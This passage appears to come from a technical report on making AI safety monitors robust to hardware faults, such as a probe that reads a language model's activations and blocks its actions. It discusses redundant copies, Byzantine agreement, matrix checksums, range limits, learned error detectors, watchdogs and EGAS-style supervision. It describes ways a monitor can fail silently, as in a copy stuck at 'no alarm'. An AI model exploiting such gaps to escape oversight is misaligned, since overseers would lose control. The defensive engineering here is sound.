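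Huang and Li injected 1,000 random bit flips into each of eight parallel programs, and no silent corruption went undetected. By the 3/n rule, this supports a miss rate below about 0.3 percent for each program. But they flipped only single bits in the arithmetic path, not in memory or control flow. A fault that skips both copies of an instruction would go undetected.

The main drawback is longer running time. Wang and colleagues tested an existing compiler method, nZDC, alongside PEEK and found that nZDC made programs take 1.65 to 2.45 times as long. *ITHICA*'s duplication of arithmetic took 2.22 times as long with a comparison after every instruction and 1.56 times as long with one after every eighth. Huang and Li report that their protected programs finished in about 60 percent of the original time, but those programs ran on many threads and the originals ran on one.

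A developer could also write the probe's sum twice by hand, but an optimising compiler may delete the second sum as redundant. *ITHICA* had to disguise its duplicates to prevent this, so a tester should confirm that the compiled program still contains both sums.

| Method | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice on one chip | Transient faults and many defects | Errors that repeat exactly | Twice the computation |
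| Two chips | Any fault in one chip that changes the result | Common causes | A second chip |
| Three chips and a vote | The same, and the monitor keeps working | Common causes, a faulty voter | Two extra chips |
| Lockstep cores | Nearly any fault in one core | Wrong inputs, shared disturbances | More than twice the area and power |
| Duplication by compiler | Wrong arithmetic | Control flow, memory, errors that repeat exactly | About 1.6 to 2.5 times the running time |

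### Why healthy copies disagree

All of these comparisons assume that two healthy copies get the same result. In floating-point arithmetic they often don't, because the computer rounds after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1.

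A GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part in parallel and combines the totals. The split depends on the kernel (the small program that does the calculation) and often on how many requests the server is processing together. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The team then wrote kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 answers in a test with a smaller model. *Towards Deterministic Inference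 in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about a third in SGLang, a popular program for serving language models.

With deterministic kernels, any difference between two copies' results is a sign of a fault, so checking for an exact match is the most sensitive comparison. But it generally requires both copies to use the same kernels on the same type of chip. This conflicts with the advice to use different chips and implementations, so a designer has to give up some sensitivity or some independence. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the conflict because whole numbers give the same sum in any order, as long as the total doesn't overflow. A probe with weights and activations rounded to whole numbers could run on very different chips and still match exactly, but the developer would need to check that the rounding doesn't hurt its accuracy.

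The alternative is a tolerance band, which accepts small differences between scores. Suppose the absolute values of the probe's 4,096 products add up to 100. If two copies read the same activations, adding the products in a different order typically changes the score by less than 0.001. If each copy reads from its own run of the model, the activations differ too. Changing the last bit of a bfloat16 number changes its value by up to 0.8 percent, and 4,096 such changes in random directions would move the score by about 0.01. Real differences could be larger because they build up from layer to layer.

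A band of 0.05 might be reasonable. A defect that zeroes one-sixteenth of the products would typically move the score by about 0.4. Errors that move the score by less than 0.05 would go undetected, but they can change the verdict only if the score is within 0.05 of the threshold.

The designer should measure the band on healthy hardware, which takes a lot of data. If healthy copies exceed the band on one token in 10,000, a server producing 1,000 tokens per second reports a false disagreement every ten seconds. To show that the rate is below one a day, the designer needs about three days of traffic with no false disagreements, by the 3/n rule.

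Comparing only the verdicts is simplest and works across any mixture of hardware, but it is a poor way to find a broken copy. A copy stuck at "no alarm" agrees with a working one on nearly every token, so if one genuine alarm is due per week and false alarms are rare, the fault goes unnoticed for a week on average. A second copy may break during that time, and the vote then fails. Comparing scores would reveal the stuck copy almost immediately if its score has stopped changing. If only its final comparison is broken, the scores still match, so it makes sense to vote on the verdicts and use the scores as an additional check for broken copies.

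### Monitors spread over several machines

If three copies send their verdicts to a single gate that can block the model, the gate can count the votes. The problem is harder if several machines must each act on the verdict, for example because each one runs part of the watched system and must stop its own part. The machines need to reach the same conclusion even though some of them may be faulty.

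If a faulty machine only crashes, every message that arrives is correct, and two copies are enough to survive one crash. A machine that sends different values to different recipients is much worse. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, and a hardware failure can cause one without an attacker. Before a Space Shuttle mission in 2008, a diode failed in a unit that passed data to the Shuttle's four main computers. According to Pike and colleagues, some computers then interpreted the same broadcast differently from others, and the system couldn't tolerate the fault.

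Three machines can't handle one such fault. Suppose A has to report its verdict to B and C, but A is faulty and sends "alarm" to B and "no alarm" to C. C then correctly reports to B that it received "no alarm". B would see the same messages if A were healthy and had sent "alarm" to both, and C were faulty, so B can't determine which machine is faulty.

A fourth machine, D, solves this. B now has three reports of A's verdict: one directly from A, and the others through C and D. If A is healthy and one of the others is faulty, two of the three reports are right. If A is faulty, then B, C and D are healthy and exchange everything they received, so all three hold the same set of reports and reach the same majority. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that a system needs more than 3f machines to tolerate f faults of this kind, so tolerating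 two faults requires seven machines. The rule assumes unsigned messages. With digital signatures that a faulty machine can't forge, C could show B the signed "no alarm", which would prove that A had sent two different values, and three machines would be enough to tolerate one fault.

Crashes cause a subtler problem when each monitor sees only part of what happened. Suppose one monitor sees the model open a restricted file, a second sees that a supervisor approved this, and a third sees that the approval had been withdrawn. Each monitor writes what it saw to a shared log, reads the log once and gives a verdict. It can't wait for the others, because a monitor that hasn't written anything may have crashed. A monitor should raise an alarm if it reads only the first entry or all three, but not if it reads only the first two.

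If the system treats any alarm as final, an early alarm from the first monitor stands even when a valid approval arrives a moment later. If it follows the majority, two monitors that read the log too early can outvote one with up-to-date information. Allowing more verdicts solves the problem. The monitors could return 0 for "nothing wrong", 1 for "alarm", 2 for "approved after all" and 3 for "approval withdrawn", and the system would act on the highest number.

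Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers proved in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring in Distributed Systems* (2014) that for some rules, no method with only two verdicts works if monitors can crash and messages can take arbitrarily long. The number of verdicts needed grows with how many times the right answer can switch as more information comes in. A monitor for a group of AI agents on different servers could easily have this problem, though a probe that judges one token from one list of activations doesn't.

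### Copilot and the airspeed experiment

Pike and colleagues built Copilot, a small language for writing monitors of this kind. An engineer describes each quantity as a stream, an endless sequence of values, and writes the rule as a formula over streams. Copilot then generates C code for the monitor. In each cycle, the monitor reads the chosen variables of the watched program, updates its own values and calls an alarm function if the data break the rule.

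The generated monitor takes a constant amount of time per cycle, so an engineer can fit it into a fixed schedule without delaying the program it monitors. It also leaves that program's code unchanged, which matters in aviation, where changing software can mean certifying it again. But because it reads values at fixed times, a monitor that is out of step with the program can skip a value or read one twice. If a variable should repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1, skipping a value makes a correct program look faulty, and reading one twice can make a faulty program look correct. The program and its monitor need a common clock and a fixed timetable. Copies of a monitor need them too, or their results will differ because they read values at different times.

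The team tested Copilot on an airspeed system in a small-scale aircraft. Aircraft measure their speed with pitot tubes, which compare the pressure of the oncoming air with that of the still air around the aircraft. Four microcontrollers read the pressure sensors. Each one sent its readings to the other three over direct links and passed on what it received, as in the example with machines A to D. It then took a majority vote over the three reports of each reading, discarded the highest and lowest of the four readings, and averaged the other two.

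For the flights, the researchers programmed one microcontroller to send different random values to each of the others. They also blocked some of the pitot tubes with a cap or sticky tape. The monitors served to detect both the software and the hardware faults. Tolerating one Byzantine fault requires at least four machines, and discarding the extreme values removes the influence of one wild reading. Each blocked tube adds another wrong reading, so when several are blocked, the healthy machines can all agree on an average that is wrong. The prototype also had a common-cause weakness, because all four microcontrollers took their timing from a single clock.

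## Checks that cost less than repeating the computation

Running the probe a second time takes almost no computation, but running a model with eight billion weights a second time doubles the computation. For the watched model, and for monitors that are themselves language models, engineers look for checks that catch errors using a few percent of the computation a second run would need. Engineers call this concurrent error detection because the checks run during the normal computation. Full duplication is the most thorough form. Lighter forms rely on arithmetic rules that a correct result must satisfy, on the normal range of the numbers, or on a classifier trained to recognise damage.

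### Checksums on a matrix product

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second. For example:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], A × B = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The 43 comes from the second row of A and the first column of B: 3 × 5 + 4 × 7.

We can check the result by adding up the columns of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplying that row by B. The columns of the product should then add up to 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, and they do. The totals must match because adding the rows and then multiplying gives the same result as multiplying and then adding. Similarly, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those sums gives the row totals the product should have, 41 and 93.

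Now suppose a fault turns the 43 into 47.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row total | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 47 | 50 | 97 | 93 |
| Column total | 66 | 72 | | |
| Predicted | 62 | 72 | | |

The sums of one column and one row are too large by 4. The wrong entry is where that column and row cross, and subtracting 4 from it restores the correct value, 43. Engineers call this method algorithm-based fault tolerance.

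For a matrix this small, the check takes more work than the multiplication. But multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and checking both rows and columns takes about 8n², so the check adds about 4/n of the original work, or about 0.1 percent for n = 4,096.

Errors in a matrix product can cancel in its row or column totals. If 19 became 23 and 43 became 39, the first column would still add up to 62, though both row totals would be wrong. Four errors at the corners of a rectangle can leave every row and column total unchanged. Correction fails with fewer errors than detection does. If both row totals and both column totals are too large by 4, the two wrong entries could lie on either diagonal. Since defective GPUs often corrupt many values at once, recomputing the product is safer than correcting it.

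Most matrix multiplications in a language model use a matrix of weights, which stays the same from token to token. The developer can therefore calculate its column sums once, at release, and store them. A mismatch can then reveal either a weight that has changed since release or an arithmetic error.

The check also works for a single token, when the second matrix shrinks to one column. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, it adds about 0.04 percent more work. ReaLM, a design by Xie and colleagues, omits this case because accelerators typically handle it in separate circuits, but the algebra is the same.

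### How much disagreement to accept

With whole numbers, any difference between the totals means an error. With rounded numbers, healthy hardware produces differences too. Suppose the machine keeps three significant digits, and every entry of A is divided by three:

A = [[0.333, 0.667], [1.00, 1.33]]

The columns now add up to 1.33 and 2.00 after rounding, which predicts a total of 24.0 for the second column of the product. But the entries of that column are 7.34 and 16.6, and their sum rounds to 23.9. The hardware made no error, so the check has to tolerate a difference of at least 0.1.

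The right tolerance depends on whether the program adds up the outputs before or after rounding them. Suppose a matrix produces 4,096 outputs per token, typically around 1 in size and with mixed signs. If the program adds them up while they are still in 32-bit format, a total unaffected by hardware errors typically differs from the prediction by a few ten-thousandths. If it first rounds them to bfloat16, the typical difference grows to about 0.1, because the total then includes 4,096 small rounding errors.

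The tolerance must also allow for the number of checks. An eight-billion-weight model with 32 layers and seven weight matrices per layer needs 224 checks per token, or 224,000 per second at 1,000 tokens per second. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a tolerance of five times the typical difference gives a false alarm about every eight seconds, while seven times gives one about every 20 days. The larger tolerance means accepting any error below about 0.7 in outputs rounded to bfloat16, but only those below about 0.002 in the 32-bit totals, so it is much better to check before rounding.

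A test written as "report an error if the difference exceeds the tolerance" misses any output that is NaN, because the difference is then also NaN and never counts as exceeding the tolerance. The test should instead pass only if the difference is within the tolerance.

### Letting harmless errors through

Rounding forces a designer to ignore small differences. ReaLM also ignores real errors that are unlikely to affect the model's output. This is meant to let a chip save energy by running at a lower voltage, without recomputing after every extra timing error that the lower voltage causes.

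ReaLM works on 8-bit whole numbers with 32-bit results, so its checksums are exact. For each column, a small circuit calculates the difference between the predicted and actual totals. It ignores differences below a cut-off, counts the rest, and repeats the multiplication at normal voltage only if the count exceeds a limit. The cut-off falls as the overall deviation grows.

Xie and colleagues set these limits by injecting errors until the model's perplexity rose by more than 0.3 or its accuracy fell by more than 0.5 percentage points. Many parts of the model tolerated a few huge errors or many tiny ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious damage. The parts just before a normalisation step tolerated only small errors.

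In simulations of one such tolerant part of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 volts raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. ReaLM used 23 percent less energy than earlier protection methods, but only 2 to 3 percent less for the sensitive parts. The added circuits increased the area of the multiplier array by 1.42 percent and its power use by 1.79 percent.

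These limits would need to be set again for a monitor. ReaLM lets a few errors of any size through in the tolerant parts of the model because they hardly change average performance. But average performance barely reflects errors on a rare dangerous token, and one large error in an activation can suppress the probe's alarm. A designer who wants to ignore small errors should inject them into the watched model and count how many alarms the probe misses on dangerous inputs that score close to the alarm threshold.

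### Limits on activation values

A program can check whether each activation falls within the normal range for its layer. To find that range, the developer runs the network without hardware errors on many inputs and records the smallest and largest activation in each layer. The program then treats any value outside the range as an error, and can raise an alarm or replace the value.

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* tested activation range checks on three image classifiers in 2021. The researchers recorded the range of activations on 143,000 training images and confirmed that no test image exceeded these ranges when the computation was error-free. The upper limits varied from 1 to 360, depending on the network and layer. They then flipped one random bit per image, in either a weight or an activation. Between 1.3 and 2.4 percent of the flips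 made the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly before. In at least 98.9 percent of those cases, some activation was outside its range. False alarms were rare for flipped weights, but for flipped activations, up to 18 percent of the alarms came from errors that did not change the classification.

Cutting an oversized activation down to the upper limit still leaves the strongest signal the layer can normally produce. Setting the activation to zero instead worked better for weights with flipped bits, which corrupt many activations at once. This reduced misclassifications by a factor of more than 50 for errors in weights and more than 38 for errors in activations.

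The paper also tested a network that classifies road users in traffic-camera images. Bit flips in its activations most often made it classify an object as "background", an error similar to a faulty probe outputting "no alarm". Setting the oversized values to zero prevented more than 91 percent of the most frequent dangerous misclassifications.

Range limits work so well in this test because the faults were bit flips, and the harmful ones almost always produced unusually large numbers. Range limits would miss the zeros that defective logic often produces, because almost any range includes zero. They would probably also miss many wrong numbers of ordinary size.

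There is less evidence for transformers, the type of network behind language models. In ReaLM's tests, the results of some components were converted back to 8 bits, which limits how large a value can get. For those components, flipping higher bits eventually stopped making the damage worse. Xie and colleagues also point out that a few activations in language models are naturally far larger than the rest. A single range for a whole layer has to include these outliers, so an ordinary activation could become many times too large and still pass. Separate limits for each of the 4,096 positions would be tighter.

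*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison. With 1,000 random flips, two published range-limit methods detected 78.5 and 82.3 percent of corrupted networks, while the paper's own method detected about 93 percent. The paper doesn't specify which network the two older methods protected, and a thousand simultaneous flips is far more than a monitor is likely to face. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing method, so I would not base a design target on it.

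For a monitor, raising an alarm on an out-of-range score is better than replacing the score with one in range. If healthy scores lie between −8 and 12 and a corrupted weight produces a score of −10³⁷, replacing that score with −8 means the monitor still raises no alarm. Limiting individual activations does, however, make it possible to prove how far one error can move the score.

The limits also need to be wider than the range of scores recorded in testing. If a developer sets them at the highest and lowest of a million healthy scores, the next healthy score has about a two in a million chance of falling outside them. At 1,000 tokens per second, that is a false alarm roughly every eight minutes. Making the range ten times wider should remove nearly all of these, and a flip in a top exponent bit would usually still push the score far outside it.

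### Classifiers trained to recognise errors

Some errors leave every number within its normal range but produce an unusual combination of numbers. Reviriego, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems*, trained a small classifier to recognise such combinations. Its inputs are the softmax outputs, the probabilities that the main network assigns to the possible answers. A healthy, accurate network usually gives one answer a high probability and the others very little, but damage tends to spread the probabilities in a noisier pattern.

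To create training examples, the researchers flipped a random bit in one of the network's parameters and ran the network again. If the answer changed, they saved the new probabilities as an example of an error. They collected 10,000 error examples and 10,000 normal ones for each of three image collections, and 2,000 of each kind for each of two language tasks. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on examples not used in training.

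When the classifier reports an error, the system reloads the parameters and runs the input again. The designer chooses how many healthy inputs to rerun needlessly. Allowing more of these false alarms catches more errors. At a setting of 10 percent, the results were:

| Main network | Task | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, larger image encoder | Three image collections | 95.3–99.6% |
| CLIP, smaller image encoder | Three image collections | 67.8–95.4% |
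| BERT | Emotion in a sentence | 99.3% |
| BERT | Finding an answer in a text | 99.3% |

CLIP matches images with descriptions, and BERT is an early language model. The paper's headline figure of more than 95 percent leaves out the weaker results with the smaller encoder. Reviriego and colleagues suggest that those results are weaker because the smaller encoder is less accurate, so its outputs look noisy even without hardware errors. That would be a problem for a monitor, because its hardest and most important inputs are those on which its confidence is low.

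The classifier takes less than a thousandth of the main network's running time. Nearly all the extra computation comes from the needless reruns, which add 10 percent at this setting.

This classifier's alarms are useful only for triggering reruns, because far too many would be false for an operator to investigate. If a GPU handles ten inputs per second and silently corrupts data once in three million hours, the published rate, then a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would produce about ten billion false alarms for every real error.

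The rerun also works only if the fault is transient. If the classifier reports an error again, the system treats the input as unusual and accepts the answer. A defective chip or a weight that is already wrong in main memory would make the second run fail too, and the system would release the wrong result. A designer could reduce this risk by tracking how often the second run also triggers an alarm, since a sudden rise would suggest a persistent fault.

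### Looking for errors in generated text

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step, so a classifier that used these probabilities would have to read a very long list hundreds of times per answer. Some providers also don't publish the full list. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models* (Zhu, Conde and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses only the finished text. Its random forest uses 16 features, including the frequencies of vowels, verbs, punctuation marks, words with capitals in the middle, and words with the same letter three times in a row.

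One study tested a classifier that detects damaged text on the output of two models, one that summarises news and one that translates Chinese into English. The classifier caught close to 90 percent of the damaged texts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and 95 percent at a false-alarm rate of about 20 percent. The check took 11 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while generating a summary took 453 milliseconds and a translation 113 milliseconds on a GPU.

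These figures probably overstate how well the method would detect new errors. For each model, Zhu and colleagues drew all the damaged texts from just 100 injected errors, then trained the classifier on 80 percent of the texts and tested it on the rest. They don't mention keeping the texts from each error in the same set, so the same corrupted weight probably produced texts in both. In the summarising model, a flip in the top exponent bit often produced the same meaningless output for every article, so the classifier may have been trained on near-copies of some test outputs. A fairer test would use one group of errors for training and a different group for testing.

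The method also can't detect faulty reasoning in fluent answers, because a false sentence can have normal grammar. If a language-model monitor answers only "harmful" or "harmless", the method can't detect a wrong answer either, because both answers are single, correctly spelled words.

### Counters inside the chip

BARE-AI adds counters to the chip that summarise each layer's activations, for example their mean, their spread and the share close to zero. A classifier compares these figures with a profile recorded on healthy runs. BARE-AI is mainly meant to detect attackers who flip bits in the weights, but it can also catch accidental flips.

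The position of the flipped bit matters here too:

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

BARE-AI detected a single random bit flip with 91.3 percent accuracy on image networks. In the main tests on language models, its detection accuracy was lower, at 74 percent for a large version of BERT and 82 to 84 percent for two small modern models. After an alarm, BARE-AI can find the most affected layers and reset extreme weights to the layer's average. This raised one image network's own accuracy from 0.1 to 67.4 percent, close to its original 69.8 percent. A language model recovered only from 22 to 27 percent, compared with 67.3 percent originally, so reloading the weights would be far better.

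The extra circuits take up less than 4 percent of the chip and add less than 3 percent to energy use, but they slow the network by about 10 percent, or about 6 percent with only 20 counters. Rahaman and colleagues calculated these figures for a tiny neural network, but measured detection with three large classifiers voting together in software. The tiny network would replace those classifiers on the chip and could be less accurate.

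### Faults the designer did not expect

| | Matrix checksums | Activation limits | Learned checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | One wrong entry always shows if the error exceeds the tolerance | A value outside the limits always shows | None |
| Measured coverage | Depends on the tolerance | At least 98.9% of harmful single flips in three image networks | About 68–99% at 10% reruns for softmax outputs; 74–98% accuracy for BARE-AI |
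| Extra cost | About 0.1% more operations for large matrices | Two comparisons per activation | Up to about 12% more running time, plus any reruns |
| Unfamiliar faults | Covered if they change the product | Missed if the values look normal | Unknown until tested |

The guarantee for matrix checksums follows from algebra, so it holds whatever caused the error. It assumes that the chip calculates and compares the totals correctly, and it covers only multiplications. Errors in normalisation, softmax or the order of the program's steps need other checks.

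A learned check offers no such guarantee, because its coverage is measured only on a particular set of faults. All the classifiers described here learned from flipped bits in weights. BARE-AI's accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points when Rahaman and colleagues trained it on one method of choosing which weight bits to flip and tested it on another. This is little evidence that it would detect a GPU setting every sixteenth product to zero or leaving an old result in memory. A designer can add such faults to the training data, but not faults that nobody has thought of.

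A check for hardware faults can be trained without examples of faults. *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2024) adds a second output to the network and trains it to give a value near 1 for every healthy input. They record the output's normal range and treat any value outside it as a sign of a fault. For networks with one-bit weights, they report fault coverage of up to 100 percent.

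This check doesn't depend on knowing the faults in advance, but Ahmed and Tahoori assume that inputs in service resemble the training data. People who try to misuse a language model often write very unusual prompts, which could trigger the check even when the hardware has made no error. The check's starting limits also exclude 7.5 percent of fault-free outputs, so a designer has to adjust them to avoid frequent false alarms.

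### The checker runs on hardware too

Each of these checks is another computation that can go wrong. Operators will notice a faulty checker that constantly reports errors, because it triggers reruns, but if a fault makes the checker approve everything, the system loses its protection while appearing to work normally. A second checker could test the first, but it would also need to be checked.

Designers end this chain of checks by making the last unchecked part as small as possible. If defects are equally likely anywhere on a chip, a comparison circuit that takes up one ten-thousandth of the area will contain, on average, one in ten thousand of them. A defect there also does no harm until something else goes wrong. A small circuit is easy to test, too. Once a minute, the system can give it two totals that differ and confirm that it reports an error.

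Matrix checksums suit this approach because most faults in the checking arithmetic make the totals disagree, which causes only a needless rerun. Faults are dangerous mainly in the final comparison and the signal that reports its result. A defect that sets both the product and the predicted totals to zero is also dangerous, because the totals would still match. Calculating the predicted totals on different circuits would help prevent this.

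A learned checker has many more places where a fault could stop it from raising an alarm. The random forest for generated text has up to 50 trees with ten levels each, so it can store about 51,000 comparison values. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues tested malware detectors that were small classifiers of the same general kind, and some faults made them miss more malware without making their output look abnormal.

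Rahaman and colleagues discuss this problem for BARE-AI. Their checker needs only a few kilobytes of data, which they would keep on the chip, where attacks that flip bits in main memory can't reach it. Particle strikes and manufacturing defects can still corrupt the data there, so the checker also needs error-correcting codes and redundant copies. The codes would add 12.5 percent to its parameter storage. Using three copies of the classifier with a majority vote would enlarge even the smallest chip they considered by less than 4 percent. Nothing checks the voter, which can also fail, as tests of the Safe-NEureka chip showed.

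### What is worth adding to the probe

A second run of the probe takes about 8,200 operations per token. The probe is so small that most checks meant to take less computation than a second run don't save any.

| Check | Operations per token | Compared with a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Second run | 8,200 | 100% |
| Column checksum | 8,200 | 100% |
| Row checksum over many tokens | 4,100 | 50% |
| Limits on every activation | 8,200 | 100% |
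| Mean and spread of the activations | 12,300 | 150% |
| Random forest of 50 trees | Up to 500, plus calculating its inputs | At least 6% |
| Limits on the score | 2 | 0.02% |

The column checksum saves no computation because the probe's weights form a matrix with only one row. The sum of one row is the row itself, so the check runs the same computation again. The row checksum adds up the activations of many tokens, runs the probe once on the total and compares the result with the sum of the separate scores. This avoids most of the multiplications but not the additions, and many chips do both in a single step, so it may save no time. The row checksum also doesn't identify which token has the wrong score.

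A random forest would take little compute but would have almost no information for detecting errors. The probe produces a single number, and a wrong score of 0.3 looks the same as a correct one.

It is therefore sensible to run the probe twice and put limits on its score. If a stored weight is wrong, both runs give the same wrong score, but that score may fall outside the limits. Matrix checksums are more useful in the watched model, in the layers up to the one the probe reads, where they can catch many corrupted activations that a second run of the probe would miss.

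Checking adds relatively little work if an operator runs many probes on the same activations, for example 100 probes for different kinds of harm. The developer can add one more probe whose weights are the sums of the other probes' weights. Its score should equal the sum of the other 100 scores, apart from rounding error. This check, called a column checksum, adds only 1 percent to the work. If the totals differ by more than rounding error, the server can run all 100 probes again for that token.

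## Noticing a stopped monitor and deciding what happens next

Running the probe twice and putting limits on its score can catch a wrong score, but a crashed probe produces no score. If the surrounding software treats a missing score as "no alarm", the watched model keeps running unmonitored. The same happens if the probe hangs, the program skips the call to the probe, or a fault leaves the verdict stuck at "no alarm". Something outside the probe has to detect these failures, and the operator has to decide in advance how the system will respond.

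### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that a program must keep resetting before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the program or cuts off its output.

One flipped bit can cause a hang. Suppose the loop over the probe's weights ends when its counter equals 4,096, and a flip changes the counter from 100 to 8,292. The counter is now past 4,096, so the loop keeps running beyond the end of the weights. One practice that Daniels lists from DO-248C is to avoid tests for equality. A loop that ends when the counter is 4,096 or more would stop at once, but it would have skipped most of the products, and a watchdog would not detect that.

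The code that delivers the verdict should reset the watchdog as its last step, because a separate timer routine could keep resetting it after the probe hangs. The timeout also has to leave time to respond. In the running example, a verdict counts as missing after 50 milliseconds, so a 30-millisecond timeout leaves 20 milliseconds.

Software can make finer checks, and AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises vehicle software, defines three kinds. Alive supervision counts how often a program passes a checkpoint, deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints, and logical supervision checks their order. If a probe should run once per token, and it passes its checkpoint only 900 times in a second while the watched model produces 1,000 tokens, the program has skipped 100 calls to the probe.

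Fraunhofer IISB's *System Monitoring Module*, part of a control program for batteries, records the time at the start and end of each task, and another task compares the elapsed time with a set maximum. The module can save violations in permanent memory, where engineers can look for a pattern later. But a check that runs on the same processor as the tasks stops when the processor does, so it can't replace the hardware timer.

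### Control-flow signatures

To detect skipped steps, the program can keep a number that records the steps it has taken. Suppose the probe has four steps: load the activations, add up the products, compare the score with the threshold, and write the verdict. The number starts at zero, and at each step the program multiplies it by ten and adds the step's number. A correct run ends with 1234. If the program skips the comparison, it ends with 124, and if it compares before adding up the products, it ends with 1324. The program sends this signature with the verdict, and the receiver rejects any verdict whose signature is wrong. The signature should also include the number of products added, because a loop that stops early, after 2,000 weights, still goes through all four steps.

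A compiler can insert such checks automatically. In *Accuracy-Area Efficient Online Fault Detection for Robust Neural Network Software-Embedded Microcontrollers*, Chang, Oh and Park divided a small image classifier into basic blocks, which are stretches of code without jumps. At the end of each block, the program sends the block's number to a detector, which compares the sequence of numbers with those it recorded in fault-free runs. The detector found every control-flow error in the tests and raised no false alarms. The extra code, which also checks values in memory, made the program 14.4 percent larger.

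That result is weaker than it sounds because Chang and colleagues corrupted the data on its way to the detector instead of making the program jump to the wrong place. Their experiment shows that the detector recognises a wrong sequence, but not how often a real fault would produce one. The classifier also had only eight nodes in its hidden layer. A signature can't detect wrong arithmetic, since a program can run every step in the right order and still compute the wrong score.

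### Why a bare heartbeat proves little

When the monitor runs on another machine, it can send a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *Deploying Health Monitoring ECU Towards Enhancing the Performance of In-Vehicle Network* (2012) describes a version for cars in which a central unit sends a message to each of the car's control units in turn, and each must acknowledge it within a set time. As long as the acknowledgements arrive, the central unit treats the control units as working properly.

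A bare heartbeat shows only that the heartbeat code is running and that the network delivers its messages. Programmers often put the heartbeat in its own thread so that heavy work can't delay it. That thread keeps sending "still running" after the probe has hung, or after a faulty update has stopped the program from calling the probe. In the 2012 design, each unit tests itself, so its acknowledgement could also show that whatever the self-test covers is working.

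A better heartbeat includes an answer that the monitor can produce only by doing its real work. For the probe, a separate supervisor could store 1,000 lists of 4,096 test activations, along with the correct score for each list. Once a second, it would send the probe a random list, and the probe would score it with the same code and weights it uses for real tokens. The lists would take up about 8 megabytes, and only the supervisor would store the correct scores.

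The random choice matters because defective GPUs sometimes leave old results in memory. If the supervisor always sent the same list, a probe that had stopped computing could pass forever with its last correct answer. With 1,000 lists whose scores all differ, an old answer has a one in 1,000 chance of matching.

### The three levels of engine control

Carmakers had to solve this problem when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with a computer, because a wrong value in that computer can make a car accelerate by itself. According to the blog article *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and VW found that their monitoring systems were almost the same and agreed on a common one, which suppliers may also use. A working group described it in the Standardized EGAS Monitoring Concept for Gasoline and Diesel Engine Control Units.

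| Level | In the engine | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Function | Reads the pedal and controls the engine's power | The watched model |
| 2. Monitor of the function | Works out a permissible value and compares the actual one with it | The probe |
| 3. Monitor of the processor | A separate chip sends test questions and checks the answers | A supervisor on a small separate processor |

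The first two levels usually share a processor because a separate monitoring computer would be expensive. Bederna and Zeller patented such an arrangement in *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a vehicle*. Sharing exposes both levels to a common-cause failure. Texas Instruments shows a design with less sharing, in which the first two levels run on different kinds of core within one chip. The third level guards against the remaining defects.

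A related patent, *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit*, describes how the separate chip tests the processor. The chip sends a test signal, the processor runs its monitoring function on selected test data and returns the result, and the chip checks whether the result is correct. This tests the program that protects the driver, whereas an unrelated sum would show only that some of the processor's circuits work.

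If the answer is wrong or doesn't arrive, the third level reacts without the processor's help, as the engineer's blog article *EGAS Architecture Concept* explains. This independence is easy to lose in a data centre. For example, if the supervisor blocks the model by sending a request to the server that runs the probe, a crash of that server stops the probe and also leaves the supervisor unable to block the model. The supervisor needs its own connection to the gate that lets the model's actions through, and preferably its own power supply and clock.

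One of the guidelines requires testing the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle, meaning each time the driver uses the car. A server may run for months without a restart, so its operator should schedule the test, for example by sending a harmless action without permission once a day and confirming that the gate blocks it. The supervisor can also fail, so the probe can occasionally give a deliberately wrong answer, on a schedule shared with the gate, to test whether the supervisor reports it.

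### Test inputs with a known verdict

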